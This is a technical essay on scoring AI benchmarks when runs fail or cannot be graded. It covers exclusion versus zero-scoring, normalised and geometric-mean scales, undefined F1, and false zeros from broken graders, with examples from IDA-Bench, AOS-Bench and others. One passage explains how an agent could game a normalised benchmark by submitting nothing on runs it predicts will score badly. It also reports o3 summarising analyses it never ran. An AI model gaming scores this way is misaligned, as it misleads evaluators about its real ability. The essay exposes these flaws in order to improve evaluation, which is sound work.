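
Excluding unscorable cases can raise or lower a model's score even when its results within each category stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and a model passes 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. An outage then removes 10 of the hard tasks, 4 of which the model would have passed.

| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
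| Full mean, with nothing missing | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Exclusion | 76 of 90, or 84.4% |
| Zero-scoring | 76 of 100, or 76% |
| Plain average of the two category means | (90% + 40%) ÷ 2, or 65% |
| Category means weighted by planned size | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80% |

The score rises under exclusion because hard tasks now make up 11% of the scored cases instead of 20%. Suppose a second, equally good model instead has 10 easy tasks that can't be scored, 9 of which it would have passed. Its score under exclusion is 71 of 90, or 78.9%, more than five points below the first model's. Counting the unscorable tasks as zero still leaves a five-point gap, with scores of 76% and 71%.

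The plain average of the category means would be 65% with or without the outage. The full mean weights every task equally, but this average gives the 20 hard tasks as much total weight as the 80 easy ones, so it isn't an estimate of the full mean. The two averages agree if the categories are the same size or the model does equally well in all of them. To recover the 80%, the evaluator has to weight each category's mean by its planned number of tasks.

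The Bazi benchmark has questions about general rules and questions about reading a particular birth chart. The chart questions are harder for models and account for 258 of the 306 invalid replies. Going by the published percentages, Kimi-K3 gave 5 invalid replies to 1,454 rule questions and 119 to 1,038 chart questions. Excluding them raises the share of rule questions in its average from 58.3% to 61.2%. With the original mix, its score on valid replies would be 79.0% instead of 79.5%. So about half a point of its four-point gain from excluding invalid replies comes from the easier mix, and the rest comes from no longer counting those replies as wrong within each type of question.

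Changing the weights can change scores and rankings even when no scores are missing. Huang recalculated results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, so that every project counted equally. Some scores moved by up to 12 points. One submission that had tied for first place fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, behind another that fell from 78.8% to 78.0%. Their uncertainty ranges overlap widely, however. In Li and Huang's results, giving the two types of question equal weight lowered every model's score by 1.6 to 2.5 points.

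An average across categories can't be computed for a system that has no scores in one of them. Huang ran into this problem in AgentRewardBench, where Llama 3.3 had no runs on one of four groups of visual web tasks. Scoring all four would have required guessing Llama 3.3's results on the missing group, so the main comparison leaves that group out for every agent.

Removing the same cases for every system at least means that all systems are scored on the same questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) does this in a side analysis, dropping 108 of 1,273 questions because they may depend on missing images. The comparison between systems is then fair, but it covers only the remaining 1,165 questions, not the original exam.

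### When there may be no missing score

The formulas assume that h exists. If a grader crashes, h exists because someone can still grade the system's finished work. If a server fails, the evaluator can usually find h by running the task again. But if the model returns an empty reply and nothing else went wrong, there is no ungraded work and no outside fault to correct. The score the model would have earned by behaving differently depends on what else one imagines changing, such as a larger token limit or a firmer prompt.

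It makes sense to call a rule biased only after stating what quantity the average is meant to estimate. Suppose system A gave blank replies on all 10 of its unscorable tasks.

- If the score should estimate how often a user gets a good result, h is 0 and exclusion is 7 points too high.
- If the score should estimate how good A's answers are when it gives one, zero-scoring is 7 points too low.
- If the score should estimate how well A would do if it had to answer, then h exists, but the evaluator needs a new experiment to find it.

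The medical benchmark includes two analyses that estimate different quantities. One covers all 1,273 questions and counts every call that failed on the first attempt as incorrect, even if a retry succeeded. The other compares two systems only on the questions to which both gave a valid response.

*ShowTellArena* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can learn office procedures from demonstrations, leaves six attempts by the agent Codex out of its average. In one of them, every answer was empty. Counting that attempt as zero would lower Codex's average from 55.4% to 54.5%, but the benchmark's documentation describes this as a "sensitivity convention", not a measurement of what Codex understood. The other five had problems with recording quality, so scoring them as zero would count faulty teaching material as poor understanding.

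An undefined metric, such as icon consistency on a page without icons, is even harder to handle because rerunning the test can't produce a score. The metric's definition has to specify whether such pages count.

When the causes are mixed, h is the average across all the unscorable tasks. Suppose A's 10 unscorable tasks are 6 blank replies and 4 grader crashes, and the score should estimate how often a user gets a good result. The blanks count as 0. If A's work on the other 4 was as good as its scored work, 70% of it would have passed, so h is 0.4 × 70%, or 28%. That is less than half of 70%, so zero-scoring comes closer to A's full mean than leaving the tasks out does. A's full mean is 65.8%, almost level with B's 66%, and neither rule on its own shows how close they are.

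### What happens to the standard error

A standard error describes how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with a new sample of similar tasks. For pass-or-fail scores on n planned cases that are independent of one another, the usual formulas are

exclusion: √[m(1 − m) ÷ (n(1 − u))]

zero-scoring: √[p(1 − p) ÷ n], where p = (1 − u)m

Excluding unscorable cases makes the average less precise because fewer cases remain. Excluding 10% of all cases increases the standard error by about 5%, and excluding half increases it by 41%. Counting unscorable cases as zero keeps every case, but the average then also varies with how many cases happen to be unscorable.

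Either rule can give the smaller standard error, depending on the pass rate on the scored tasks. For system A, the two standard errors are almost identical, at 4.8 percentage points. If system A still had 10 of its 100 tasks missing but passed 95% of the others, the standard error would be 2.3 points under exclusion and 3.5 under zero-scoring. At a pass rate of 20%, it would be 4.2 points under exclusion and 3.8 under zero-scoring. When only a few cases are missing, the two standard errors are equal at a pass rate of about two thirds.

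A smaller standard error doesn't make a rule more accurate. If every case in a benchmark were unscorable, counting them as zero would give an average of 0% with a standard error of 0, even though the evaluator would have learned nothing about the quality of the system's work.

Neither formula includes the bias. If A had attempted 10,000 tasks with the same proportions, its standard error under either rule would be about half a point. Its full mean could still be anywhere between the worst-case bounds of 63% and 73%, depending on how many of the 1,000 missing tasks it would have passed. The formulas also assume that cases fail independently. When one outage removes hundreds of runs at once, as in the bursts that Järviniemi and colleagues saw, the formula for zero-scoring gives a standard error that is too small.

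With only 100 tasks, sampling error leaves the order of A and B uncertain under either rule. If the two samples are independent, the difference has a standard error of nearly 7 points, which is more than A's 4-point lead or its 3-point deficit. Comparing the systems task by task would usually be more precise, but close rankings often remain uncertain even then. Among the 45 pairs in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified, Huang found 39 in which the data couldn't establish a winner by a margin of two points. The reversal between A and B comes from averaging the same runs in two ways, not from sampling error, so it would remain if each system attempted a million tasks with the same proportions of passes and missing scores.

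## When is zero the wrong number for a failed run?

Counting an unscorable case as zero can't make an average too high as long as higher scores are better and no score can be negative. Many benchmarks don't meet both conditions, and on some of them a failed run counted as zero scores better than a run that worked.

### What 0 stands for on a normalised scale

Benchmarks that combine very different tasks often rescale the raw scores before averaging them. The usual formula is

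z = (s − b) ÷ (r − b)

Here s is the raw score, b is the score of a baseline, such as random guessing, and r is the score of a reference, such as an expert's solution. The normalised score, z, is 0 for a system that matches the baseline, 1 for one that matches the reference, and negative for one that does worse than the baseline.

In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues proposed a formula of this form for comparing AI agents across Atari games. One of their agents scored 16 points in Boxing and 6,459 in H.E.R.O., so Boxing would hardly have affected a plain average of the raw scores. They tried several ways of choosing the two anchor scores, and 0 means something different under each. If the anchors are the worst and best scores of 37 simple agents, such as one that repeats a single action, 0 is the worst simple agent's score. If the anchors are the worst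 and best scores among the systems being compared, 0 is the score of whichever system came last.

When scores are normalised between the lowest and highest results among the compared systems, recording one failed run as a raw 0 can change the other systems' scores. In H.E.R.O., the five learning agents scored between 2,720 and 6,459. One of them, RAM, scored 3,281, or 0.15 after normalisation. If the lowest agent had crashed and the evaluator had entered 0 for it, RAM's normalised score would have risen to 0.51 with no change in its play.

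In some games, a raw score of 0 isn't low. A human beginner averaged −2 in Boxing, so a failed run recorded as 0 would have scored higher than the human. In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, an agent that took no action did better than the learning agents because it never lost a point.

The effect of a zero also depends on whether the evaluator enters it before or after normalising. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gets 25% right, so b is 0.25, and r can be 1, a perfect score. A 0 entered before normalising becomes (0 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or −0.33. A 0 entered after normalising stays 0, the same score as random guessing.

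Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 such questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and its other 20 replies are blank.

| Treatment of the 20 blank replies | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| Raw 0, entered before normalising | 0.467 |
| 0, entered after normalising | 0.533 |
| Exclusion | 0.667 |

Scoring failed runs as zero before rescaling gives a result 0.067 away from scoring them as zero afterwards. That gap is the unscorable share, 0.2, multiplied by b ÷ (r − b), yet the code for the two methods can look almost identical. A zero entered after rescaling gives the model the same credit, on average, as a random guess. MMLU-Pro's original script made such a guess for each unreadable reply. This credit is hard to justify if the score should estimate how often a user gets a correct answer.

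### A benchmark on which failing would have paid

*IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as agents on 25 data-analysis tasks from Kaggle, a website where people share data-science work. Another model played a user who gave instructions in stages, and the agent had to save its predictions in a file with a set format. The benchmark then compared these predictions with those from a human analyst's original work. On its normalised scale, 0 means the agent did as well as the human, 0.5 means it closed half the gap between the human's result and a perfect one, and −1 means it fell short of the human by as much as the human fell short of perfection.

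All six models averaged below 0, counting only the runs that produced a valid file. The last column below shows what the averages would be if each invalid run counted as 0.

| Model | Valid runs | Average of valid runs | Average with 0 for invalid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 96% | −0.025 | −0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | −0.045 | −0.040 |
| o3 | 12% | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | −0.207 | −0.207 |
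| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | −0.296 | −0.284 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | −1.315 | −0.894 |

Scoring failed runs as zero would have moved OpenAI's o3 from third place to first, even though it produced a valid file on only 3 of the 25 tasks and sometimes summarised an analysis without having written or run any code. Each of its 22 failures would have counted as a result on a par with a human analyst's.

The benchmark's main ranking avoids this problem because it uses the share of all runs that match or beat the human. An invalid run can't do either, so o3 comes last at 4%. A 0 is the lowest possible result on that pass-or-fail scale, but on the normalised scale it is above all six averages. Excluding invalid runs also disadvantages the other models. With only three valid files, o3 ranked ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which submitted a valid file every time.

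Suppose an agent completes eight runs with an average score of −0.20 and fails two. The eight scores add up to −1.6, so counting the failures as zero and dividing by ten gives −0.16, which is higher than the average without them. This is the case where h is negative in the earlier formula for the error of zero-scoring, −uh.

An agent therefore gains by failing whenever it would otherwise do worse than the baseline. If four of the eight completed runs scored +0.2 and the other four −0.6, the agent could raise its score to 0.8 ÷ 10, or +0.08, by submitting nothing on the four bad ones. It could identify them by checking its predictions against training data it had set aside. A developer could build that check into the agent and climb the ranking without making it any better at data analysis. If failed runs were excluded instead, the same trick would raise the score even further, to +0.20.

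### Scales on which lower is better

Lower is better for error rates, prediction losses and rates of harmful behaviour, so a raw 0 is a perfect score. The normalisation formula still works for these measures because the numerator and denominator both change sign. If the baseline has an error of 0.5 and the reference an error of 0.1, a system with an error of 0.3 gets (0.3 − 0.5) ÷ (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A crashed run recorded as an error of 0 gets 1.25, which is better than the reference's score of 1.

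The size of this mistake depends on how close the reference is to perfection. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that make repeated attempts at machine-learning problems, including ten Kaggle competitions. They set 0 at the score of a do-nothing submission, such as one that predicts the same class frequencies for every item, and 100 at the threshold for a gold medal. The table shows what a raw 0 would become on their scale in five of the competitions.

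| Competition | Metric | Do-nothing score | Gold threshold | Normalised value of a raw 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | Word overlap, higher is better | 0.593 | 0.727 | −444 |
| Insult detection | Ranking quality (AUC), higher is better | 0.5 | 0.833 | −150 |
| Patent phrases | Correlation, higher is better | 0 | 0.870 | 0 |
| Iceberg detection | Log loss, lower is better | 0.693 | 0.114 | 120 |
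| Chatbot preferences | Log loss, lower is better | 1.096 | 0.984 | 978 |

Depending on the competition, a raw score of 0 could be a disaster, the same as doing nothing, or far better than a gold medal. In the chatbot competition, the gold threshold is only slightly better than the do-nothing score, and a perfect loss of 0 is nearly ten times as far from the do-nothing score as the gold threshold is. Because that competition has a weight of 2 out of 14, one raw 0 there would add about 140 points to the overall average. Reaching the gold threshold in all ten competitions would give an average of only 100.

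Tam and colleagues avoid this by giving invalid attempts no score. Each agent makes 100 attempts at a competition, and its result is the score of its best valid attempt. An invalid attempt uses up one of the 100 but can't become the best, so leaving failures out is much safer here than in an average. Each run also starts from a weak but working solution, which is scored as attempt 0, so an agent whose own 100 attempts all failed should still have a result close to 0.

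Safety tests need particular care because developers hope to find a low rate of harm. Suppose a grader finds 10 harmful replies among 80 and crashes on another 20. Scoring the crashes as 0, meaning harmless, gives a harm rate of 10%, compared with 12.5% among the replies it could judge. If those 20 replies had been blank, the 0 would be a real measurement, because a blank reply has no harmful content.

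### Speed-ups and geometric means

Some benchmarks measure how much faster an agent can make a program run. The speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, so an unchanged running time gives 1× and half the running time gives 2×. If the new program gives wrong results, its speed-up has no meaning, and entering 0 would imply that the program never finishes.

Benchmark authors often combine speed-ups with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root of the product. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), for example, uses it for kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, however good the other results are. Entering a tiny number instead only moves the problem, because the mean then depends on how tiny it is. Suppose an agent doubles the speed of nine programs and breaks a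 tenth:

| Value entered for the broken program | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| None (exclusion) | 2.00× |
| 1× | 1.87× |
| 0.01× | 1.18× |
| 0.001× | 0.94× |
| 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who chose 0.001× would report that the agent makes programs slower overall, while one who chose 0.01× would report that it makes them faster.

Harmonic means are even more sensitive to low values. A harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of 1 ÷ speed-up, so a speed-up of 0 would require dividing by zero. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for running many agent benchmarks in one format, uses this mean for AlgoTune, a set of 154 tasks on making algorithms faster. To check the measurements, its developers timed the baseline solution against itself and confirmed that the speed-up was close to 1×.

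A speedup of 1× is a natural choice for a broken program, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in the geometric mean for *Accelerate Bench*, a set of 32 tasks in which agents speed up scientific software. They replace a run if an outage stops it, but they count a program as 1× if its output is incorrect or if it is correct but slower than the original. They describe the 1× as an "aggregation convention", since nobody ran the old program in place of the broken one. It does match what a careful engineer would do, which is to keep the old program after testing the new one and finding that it doesn't work.

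A neutral score for a failed run can become extreme when scores are rescaled. In a side analysis of twelve agents, Liu and colleagues divided each speed-up by the best that any agent had achieved on the same task, then took the harmonic mean. On one task the best speed-up was 89× and Kimi K3's program was incorrect, so its score of 1× became 1/89. That one score made up almost 60% of the sum of reciprocals in Kimi K3's harmonic mean and put it last, compared with eleventh on the benchmark's main score.

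*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by never assigning a speed-up to an incorrect program. It asks models to write faster kernels for 250 tasks and proposes fast_p, the share of all tasks on which the kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as the original. An incorrect kernel stays in the denominator and counts as a failure at every value of p. At p = 1, however, a kernel that is 1% faster counts as much as one that is 50 times as fast, so the paper also plots how the share changes as p rises.

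Even fast_p needs a valid running time for the original program. When Tam and colleagues reused KernelBench, they dropped one task because they had no such time, so they could not have calculated a speed-up for even a good kernel. They also dropped three tasks whose correct output is zero or indistinguishable from it, because a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed.

### Metrics that become 0 ÷ 0

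Sometimes a perfect answer has no score. Suppose a model has to list the allergies mentioned in a patient's notes. A common metric for such tasks is F1, which rewards finding the right items and penalizes both misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If the notes mention no allergies and the model lists none, there are no hits, false alarms or misses, and F1 is 0 ÷ 0. Recording a 0 would give the model the lowest possible score for a correct answer.

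Python programmers often calculate F1 with the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where the `zero_division` setting determines the result when the calculation would divide by zero. According to the documentation page *sklearn.metrics.f1 score*, the function returns 0 with a warning by default. The programmer can instead choose 0 without a warning, 1, or NaN, which leaves the value out of the average. The NaN option dates from version 1.3.

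The choice can hide a difference between two models. Suppose both average 0.8 on six sets of notes that mention allergies, and another four sets mention none. Model A correctly lists nothing for all four, while model B invents an allergy for one. B's false alarm gives an ordinary F1 of 0, because the denominator is now 1 instead of 0.

| Value for 0 ÷ 0 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the default) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
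| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| NaN (exclusion) | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Under the default, inventing an allergy doesn't put B behind A, because A's correct answer also gets 0. Exclusion does separate the two models, but it averages A over six sets of notes and B over seven. It also means that notes without allergies can lower a model's average but never raise it.

A value of 1 fits this example best, because listing nothing was the right answer. But if 90 out of 100 notes mention no allergies, a model that always returns an empty list gets 0.90 without finding a single allergy. Reporting separate scores for notes with and without allergies would expose this. Another solution is to calculate one F1 from the total hits, false alarms and misses across all notes. Notes without allergies then affect the score only when the model raises a false alarm on them.

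The normalisation formula can break down in the same way, because it divides by r − b. If the human's result in IDA-Bench is perfect, there is no gap to measure. Li and colleagues suggest giving the agent 0 if it is perfect too, and a negative score such as −1 if it isn't. Scores also become unstable when the gap is small. Bellemare and colleagues found this in the Atari game Freeway when they divided by a random agent's average score, which was close to 0. Scores of 10 to 20 points turned into thousands.

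For a few metrics, 0 is a sensible value for an undefined result. HELM's measure of social bias becomes 0 ÷ 0 if a model answers "unknown" to every question. A score of 0 fits this case because it means no bias, and a model that never chose a stereotyped answer or its opposite has shown no bias.

### What to enter instead

If a failed run has to stay in the denominator, the evaluator can give it the lowest possible score or the baseline's score. The evaluator can also clip the scale by raising every negative score to 0, so that no completed run scores below a failed one. The table applies these rules to the agent with four runs at +0.2, four at −0.6 and two failures, assuming the lowest possible score is −1.

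| Rule | Average |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | −0.20 |
| Worst attainable value, −1 | −0.36 |
| Baseline's value, 0 | −0.16 |
| Clipping, with 0 for failed runs | +0.08 |

If a failed run is given the worst attainable score, no agent can gain by failing, because no completed run can score lower. On an accuracy test, the evaluator enters a raw 0 before normalising. On an error scale from 0 to 1, the worst value is 1, which normalises to −1.25 in the earlier example with a baseline of 0.5 and a reference of 0.1.

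The resulting average doesn't show how well the agent does when it finishes. In the table, the two failures contribute −2 to a total of −3.6, more than all eight completed runs together. Assigning the worst value can also be too harsh. In a ranking test such as insult detection, the worst possible submission puts every item in exactly the wrong order, which an agent that submits no file hasn't done. That order is much worse than the random order behind the do-nothing score.

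Many scales have no worst value, since an error or a running time can grow without limit. Evaluators then have to pick a penalty for failed runs, as solver competitions do for unfinished problems, and the ranking can depend on their choice. If each invalid run in IDA-Bench had counted as −1, o3 would have averaged −0.89 and come fifth, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at −1.21. At −2, o3 would have averaged −1.77 and come last, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have dropped behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

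Giving a failed run the baseline's score makes sense when the user has something to fall back on, such as the original program or an analyst's existing forecast. The average then estimates how much the user gains by trying the agent and discarding its failures. However, it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails from one that works but adds nothing. An agent that would score below the baseline also still does better by failing, unless the user would discard bad results too.

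Clipping assumes that the user does that. It removes the reward for failing, since a failed run now has the lowest score on the scale. But it does so by giving every agent the +0.08 that the earlier one could have got by withholding its bad work. An agent whose completed runs average well below the baseline now appears above it. This misleads users who can't tell good results from bad ones, because they would also rely on the runs that scored −0.6.

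Clipping also gives very different outcomes the same score. The main score in Accelerate Bench is the share of running time saved, with 0 for any program that is broken or no faster. In an earlier version of the benchmark, 98 of 384 runs got 0. Of these, 59 had produced incorrect programs and 39 had produced correct programs that saved no time. An engineer who installed one of the correct programs would have wasted some effort, but one who installed an incorrect program might have published false results.

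Random measurement errors don't cancel out after clipping. When Liu and colleagues timed the unmodified programs for all 32 tasks, the measured speed-ups ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×. Clipping raises readings below 1× to 1× and leaves higher ones unchanged, so an agent that changed nothing would score slightly above 0 on average.

A separate count of zeros recovers some of the lost information. In *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested models on rebuilding 522 software packages. They set 0 at the number of tests that pass with no code and 1 at the number that pass with the original code. They clip scores to that range and enter 0 for runs without an admissible score. The best model averaged 0.318. They also report that it got 0 on 41.0% of the tasks, from which a reader can calculate that it averaged about 0.54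 on the rest. An appendix separates valid runs that earned 0 from runs without an admissible score.

The evaluator must also decide whether to clip each question's score or only the average. On the four-option test, a correct answer normalises to 1 and a wrong one to −0.33. Clipping each question raises the wrong answers to 0, which turns the normalised score back into plain accuracy, so a model that guesses at random would score about 0.25 instead of 0. Clipping only the average keeps the correction for guessing.

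## How often does a recorded zero come from a broken grader?

The rules so far apply only to runs that the evaluator knows to be unscorable. They don't cover false zeros, which occur when the grader or the machinery fails and the software records an ordinary 0. Coverage then appears to be 100%, and the model loses points for work that was never graded.

The share of zeros that are false varies widely. In one audit described below, about four in five recorded zeros received different scores when researchers regraded the work. On one task in another benchmark, all 189 zeros were recorded because the judge model couldn't run.

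False zeros often come from a careless default. A grading script may write 1 if the tests succeed and 0 otherwise, so it records a 0 for a missing test program as well as for a wrong answer. A script that calls a judge model has the same fault if it returns 0 whenever the call fails. Inspect has an "unscored" result to keep such failures separate from real zeros.

False zeros lower an average just as zero-scoring does, except that the evaluator doesn't know how many there are.

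### A missing test program

AOS-Bench (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how well AI agents manage several jobs at once on one computer. Each of five agents does every task in isolation and also in a stream, where new tasks arrive while it works. The stream has 10 tasks in a medium workload and 20 in a heavy one. The benchmark compares each agent's scores on the same tasks in the two settings, and the score is usually lower in the stream.

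Zhu and colleagues call a recorded 0 false if the grader never ran. To find such cases, they looked for the line that a test program prints when it finishes, such as "3 passed" or "2 failed". If the grader's output had no such line, they concluded that no test had run. They didn't search for error messages, because the wording differs between graders.

They found 153 false zeros in ten tasks, 101 of them in streams and 52 in tasks done alone. Four of the tasks account for 129 of the false zeros, including 50 from biped-contact-dynamics.

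An eleventh task relied on a judge model, which needed an API key that the test environment didn't provide. Every call failed, so the grader gave all 189 recorded samples a score of 0, even though the transcripts show that some agents had produced the required output.

The team had checked in advance that a reference solution, meaning a known correct answer, got full marks on each task, but this check missed the fault. The tasks come from other benchmarks, where these graders run in a separate container that includes pytest, a common program for running tests. The team's software lost the separate-container setting when it merged the tasks, so about twenty graders ran in the agent's own container, which doesn't include pytest.

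Some reference solutions install pytest, so it was present when the grader started during the check, and the task passed. In a real run the agent never sees the reference solution, so pytest may be missing and the grader may stop with the message "command not found". The biped task passed the check but still produced 50 false zeros.

Running each grader after an agent that does nothing would have exposed the fault, but only if the evaluator checked the output for a line such as "1 failed". A working grader would also score that run 0.

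### Why the team dropped whole tasks

Deleting only the 153 false zeros would have kept more data, but the remaining scores on that task would come only from runs in which the agent had installed pytest for its own use, which makes the grader work. If careful agents install pytest more often because they test their own work, whether a run has a score would depend partly on how good the work is, a problem known as informative missingness.

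Zhu and colleagues therefore removed all eleven tasks for every agent, whether the tasks were run in streams or alone. This left 87 of the 100 task slots in the medium workloads and 79 of 100 in the heavy ones.

A false zero makes an agent's loss look too large if it occurs in a stream, but too small if it occurs on a task done alone, because that lowers the score used for comparison. Removing the tasks changed the results on heavy workloads by between −3.8 and +5.6 points, depending on the agent.

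Claude Opus 5 had the smallest loss on heavy workloads whether or not the faulty tasks were counted. Kimi-K3 came second with them included, losing 19.9 points. Without them, its loss fell to 19.3 points, but it dropped to fourth because GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-sol overtook it. GLM-5.3 moved up to second, so its loss must have shrunk by more than 4 points. The agents are ranked by how much they lost, not how much they completed, and Kimi-K3 still scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 in the heavy streams, at 46.0% against 44.4%.

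Some of the change may come from the new mix of tasks, since removing a task doesn't show what score the agents deserved on it. Each agent also scored 0 on some tasks when it did them alone. These tasks can only reduce its measured loss, and the order depends on whether they are included. The last column below leaves them out as well.

| Agent | Change on heavy workloads, eleven faulty tasks removed | Change with the agent's zero-baseline tasks also removed |
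|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −13.0 | −15.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | −15.7 | −26.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −18.1 | −25.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | −19.3 | −24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −22.7 | −32.7 |

Kimi-K3 returns to second place and GLM-5.3 drops to fourth, but most of these extra zeros are probably real failures. They involve 16 tasks, and at least one other agent solved 12 of them alone, so those graders can award points. Zhu and colleagues keep these tasks in the main result because removing them would give each agent a different test.

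### Zeros that a search for test results misses

A grader can run properly and still give a zero that the agent had no fair chance to avoid. In AOS-Bench, the graders for three other tasks check the same file, result.txt. Five medium workloads contain two of these tasks, and their graders start only after the stream has ended, when the file holds just one task's output. The two tasks never both passed in the 75 runs of these workloads, although each passes on its own.

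The grader prints an ordinary failure in these cases, so the search for a result line doesn't flag them. Zhu and colleagues kept the tasks and reported the problem as a limitation. They estimate that the problem lowers medium stream scores by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points, depending on the agent, without changing the agents' ranking.

The search also counts a line such as "1 error" as evidence that the grader ran. Pytest prints this when it can't load a test file. The agent may be at fault, for example if it never wrote the program the test needs, or the benchmark may lack a library. Somebody has to read the message to find out which.

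### Runs that never reached the grader

Zhu and colleagues also set rules for whether a whole run is usable. A run needs a score record, a transcript and at least eight steps, and its log must show no truncated output, provider throttling, unavailable model or failed grader download. Of the 1,345 runs they checked, 36 broke these rules, all because they had stopped before grading, and none of those received a score. Technical faults stopped 34 of them, and Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in the other two.

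In all 29 attempts at one medium workload, Codex, the software that runs GPT-5.6-sol, failed to install a package it needed before making any call to the model. The other four agents don't need that package and completed all their runs there. Zhu and colleagues left the workload out of GPT-5.6-sol's stream score, which is 70.9% on the other nine workloads. Counting it as zero would have lowered the score to 63.8% and put GPT-5.6-sol behind Kimi-K3, which scored 68.1%.

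AOS-Bench gives a zero for each task that an agent never claims. On heavy workloads, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 48% of the tasks unclaimed. Those zeros are fair because managing the queue is part of what the benchmark tests.

### Failed calls recorded as ratings

In *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, Lam, Li and Lyu (2026) studied how camera angle, lighting and caption wording affect the scores of computer-generated 3D rooms. They kept 300 rooms fixed, varied these settings, and had 20 automatic evaluators score the resulting pictures. One evaluator, GPT-4o, rated how well each picture matched its caption on a scale from 0 to 100.

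The program that called GPT-4o recorded a 0 when a request failed, when a reply was unreadable, and when GPT-4o gave a rating of 0. Of the 120,270 scores in the file, 2,333 were zeros, and it was impossible to tell from the score alone whether GPT-4o had given that rating or the grading had failed.

Lam and colleagues first re-scored 13 zeros that affected a test of whether evaluators notice scrambled furniture, and eight became non-zero. They later re-scored all 2,333 zeros, and 1,846 (79%) became non-zero, with an average score of about 15. The other 487 stayed at zero. GPT-4o explained each one by naming objects missing from the picture, so they are probably real ratings.

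The 79% may overstate how many of the original calls had failed. Lam and colleagues made up to six attempts, repeating the call as long as the result was zero or an error. If GPT-4o rated a poor picture 0 on most attempts but 10 on one, this procedure could replace a genuine 0 with the 10. With a log of the original errors, they could have counted the failed calls directly.

Replacing the zeros raises the overall average by only about 0.23 points out of 100 (1,846 × 15.25 ÷ 120,270). But the study was about how much scores vary, and false zeros affect that far more. Its measure is the gap between a room's highest and lowest scores, divided by the room's average. If a room scores 40, 45 and 50 with three captions, the measure is 10 ÷ 45, or 22%. If a failed call turns the 40 into a 0, the measure becomes 50 ÷ 31.7, or 158%.

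For GPT-4o, the average of this measure across captions fell from 96.9% with the zeros as recorded to 87.5% after re-scoring, and from 60.6% to 47.6% on a smaller set of common captions. Caption wording still mattered, but the failed calls had exaggerated its effect.

Deleting every zero would also have discarded real ratings, mainly bad marks for two of the six systems that generated the rooms. Those two, Reason-3D and HSM, account for three quarters of the 487 zeros that remained.

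### Judge models that give no verdict

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judge models changed their verdicts when the same requests were worded differently. In one task, the judge picks which of two passages from a medical collection is more relevant to a topic. A Claude Sonnet model produced no verdict for nearly half of these requests, declining about a quarter and giving unreadable output for another 22%. Claude Haiku declined none and gave unreadable output for 1%.

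Suppose a benchmark used each of these judges to mark the same system, whose correct score is 80%, and recorded every missing verdict as 0. If the judges failed at these rates on good and bad answers alike, the system would score 79% with Haiku and about 42% with Sonnet.

Leaving out the missing verdicts would restore the 80% in this example, but only because of that assumption. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that verdicts don't go missing at random, and that those on sensitive topics are the most likely to be lost.

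To count these failures, an evaluator must recognise each company's label for a declined request. Anthropic uses "refusal", services compatible with OpenAI's interface use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A program that checks for only one of these labels would miss refusals by the other companies' models and could misclassify them as formatting errors.

In another task, two judges stopped when the API account ran out of credit, one after 44 of 260 rows and the other after 170. The software withheld both results because it had too few scored items.

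Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found a much smaller effect. Seven models made 52,500 judgements of whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, and about 5.8% of these judgements had no readable verdict. Zhang and Martinez counted the unreadable ones as "agrees", then as "disagrees", and then dropped them. The choice changed the judges' total error rates by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the seven models.

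This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the measure partly hides the problem. The total error rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts plus the share of right answers that it rejects. Counting an unreadable verdict as "agrees" raises the first share and lowers the second. Suppose a share u of the verdicts is unreadable, equally among right and wrong answers, and the readable ones have a total error rate of E. Compared with dropping the unreadable verdicts, counting them all as "agrees" or all as "disagrees" changes the total by

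u × (1 − E)

A judge that guesses at random has an E of 1, so the change is zero no matter how many verdicts are unreadable. More than half of the failures came from Gemma 3 1B, which was close to that level, with an E of 0.908 on the easier questions with the standard prompt. It gave unreadable output for 23% of its ratings, and the formula gives a change of only about 0.02 for those figures. In a benchmark that reports the share of answers a judge accepts, counting the same 23% as accepted instead of rejected would raise the score by 23 percentage points.

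The prompt also affects how often a judge fails. Zhang and Martinez had each judge rate every item ten times. When they added a request to rate each item's difficulty, Gemma 3 1B gave at least three readable verdicts on only 131 of 250 items.

### How to find false zeros

The simplest protection is to store each case's status separately from its score and leave the score empty when the grader fails.

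| What happened | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran and the work failed them | Graded | 0 |
| The test program was missing | Grader error | Empty |
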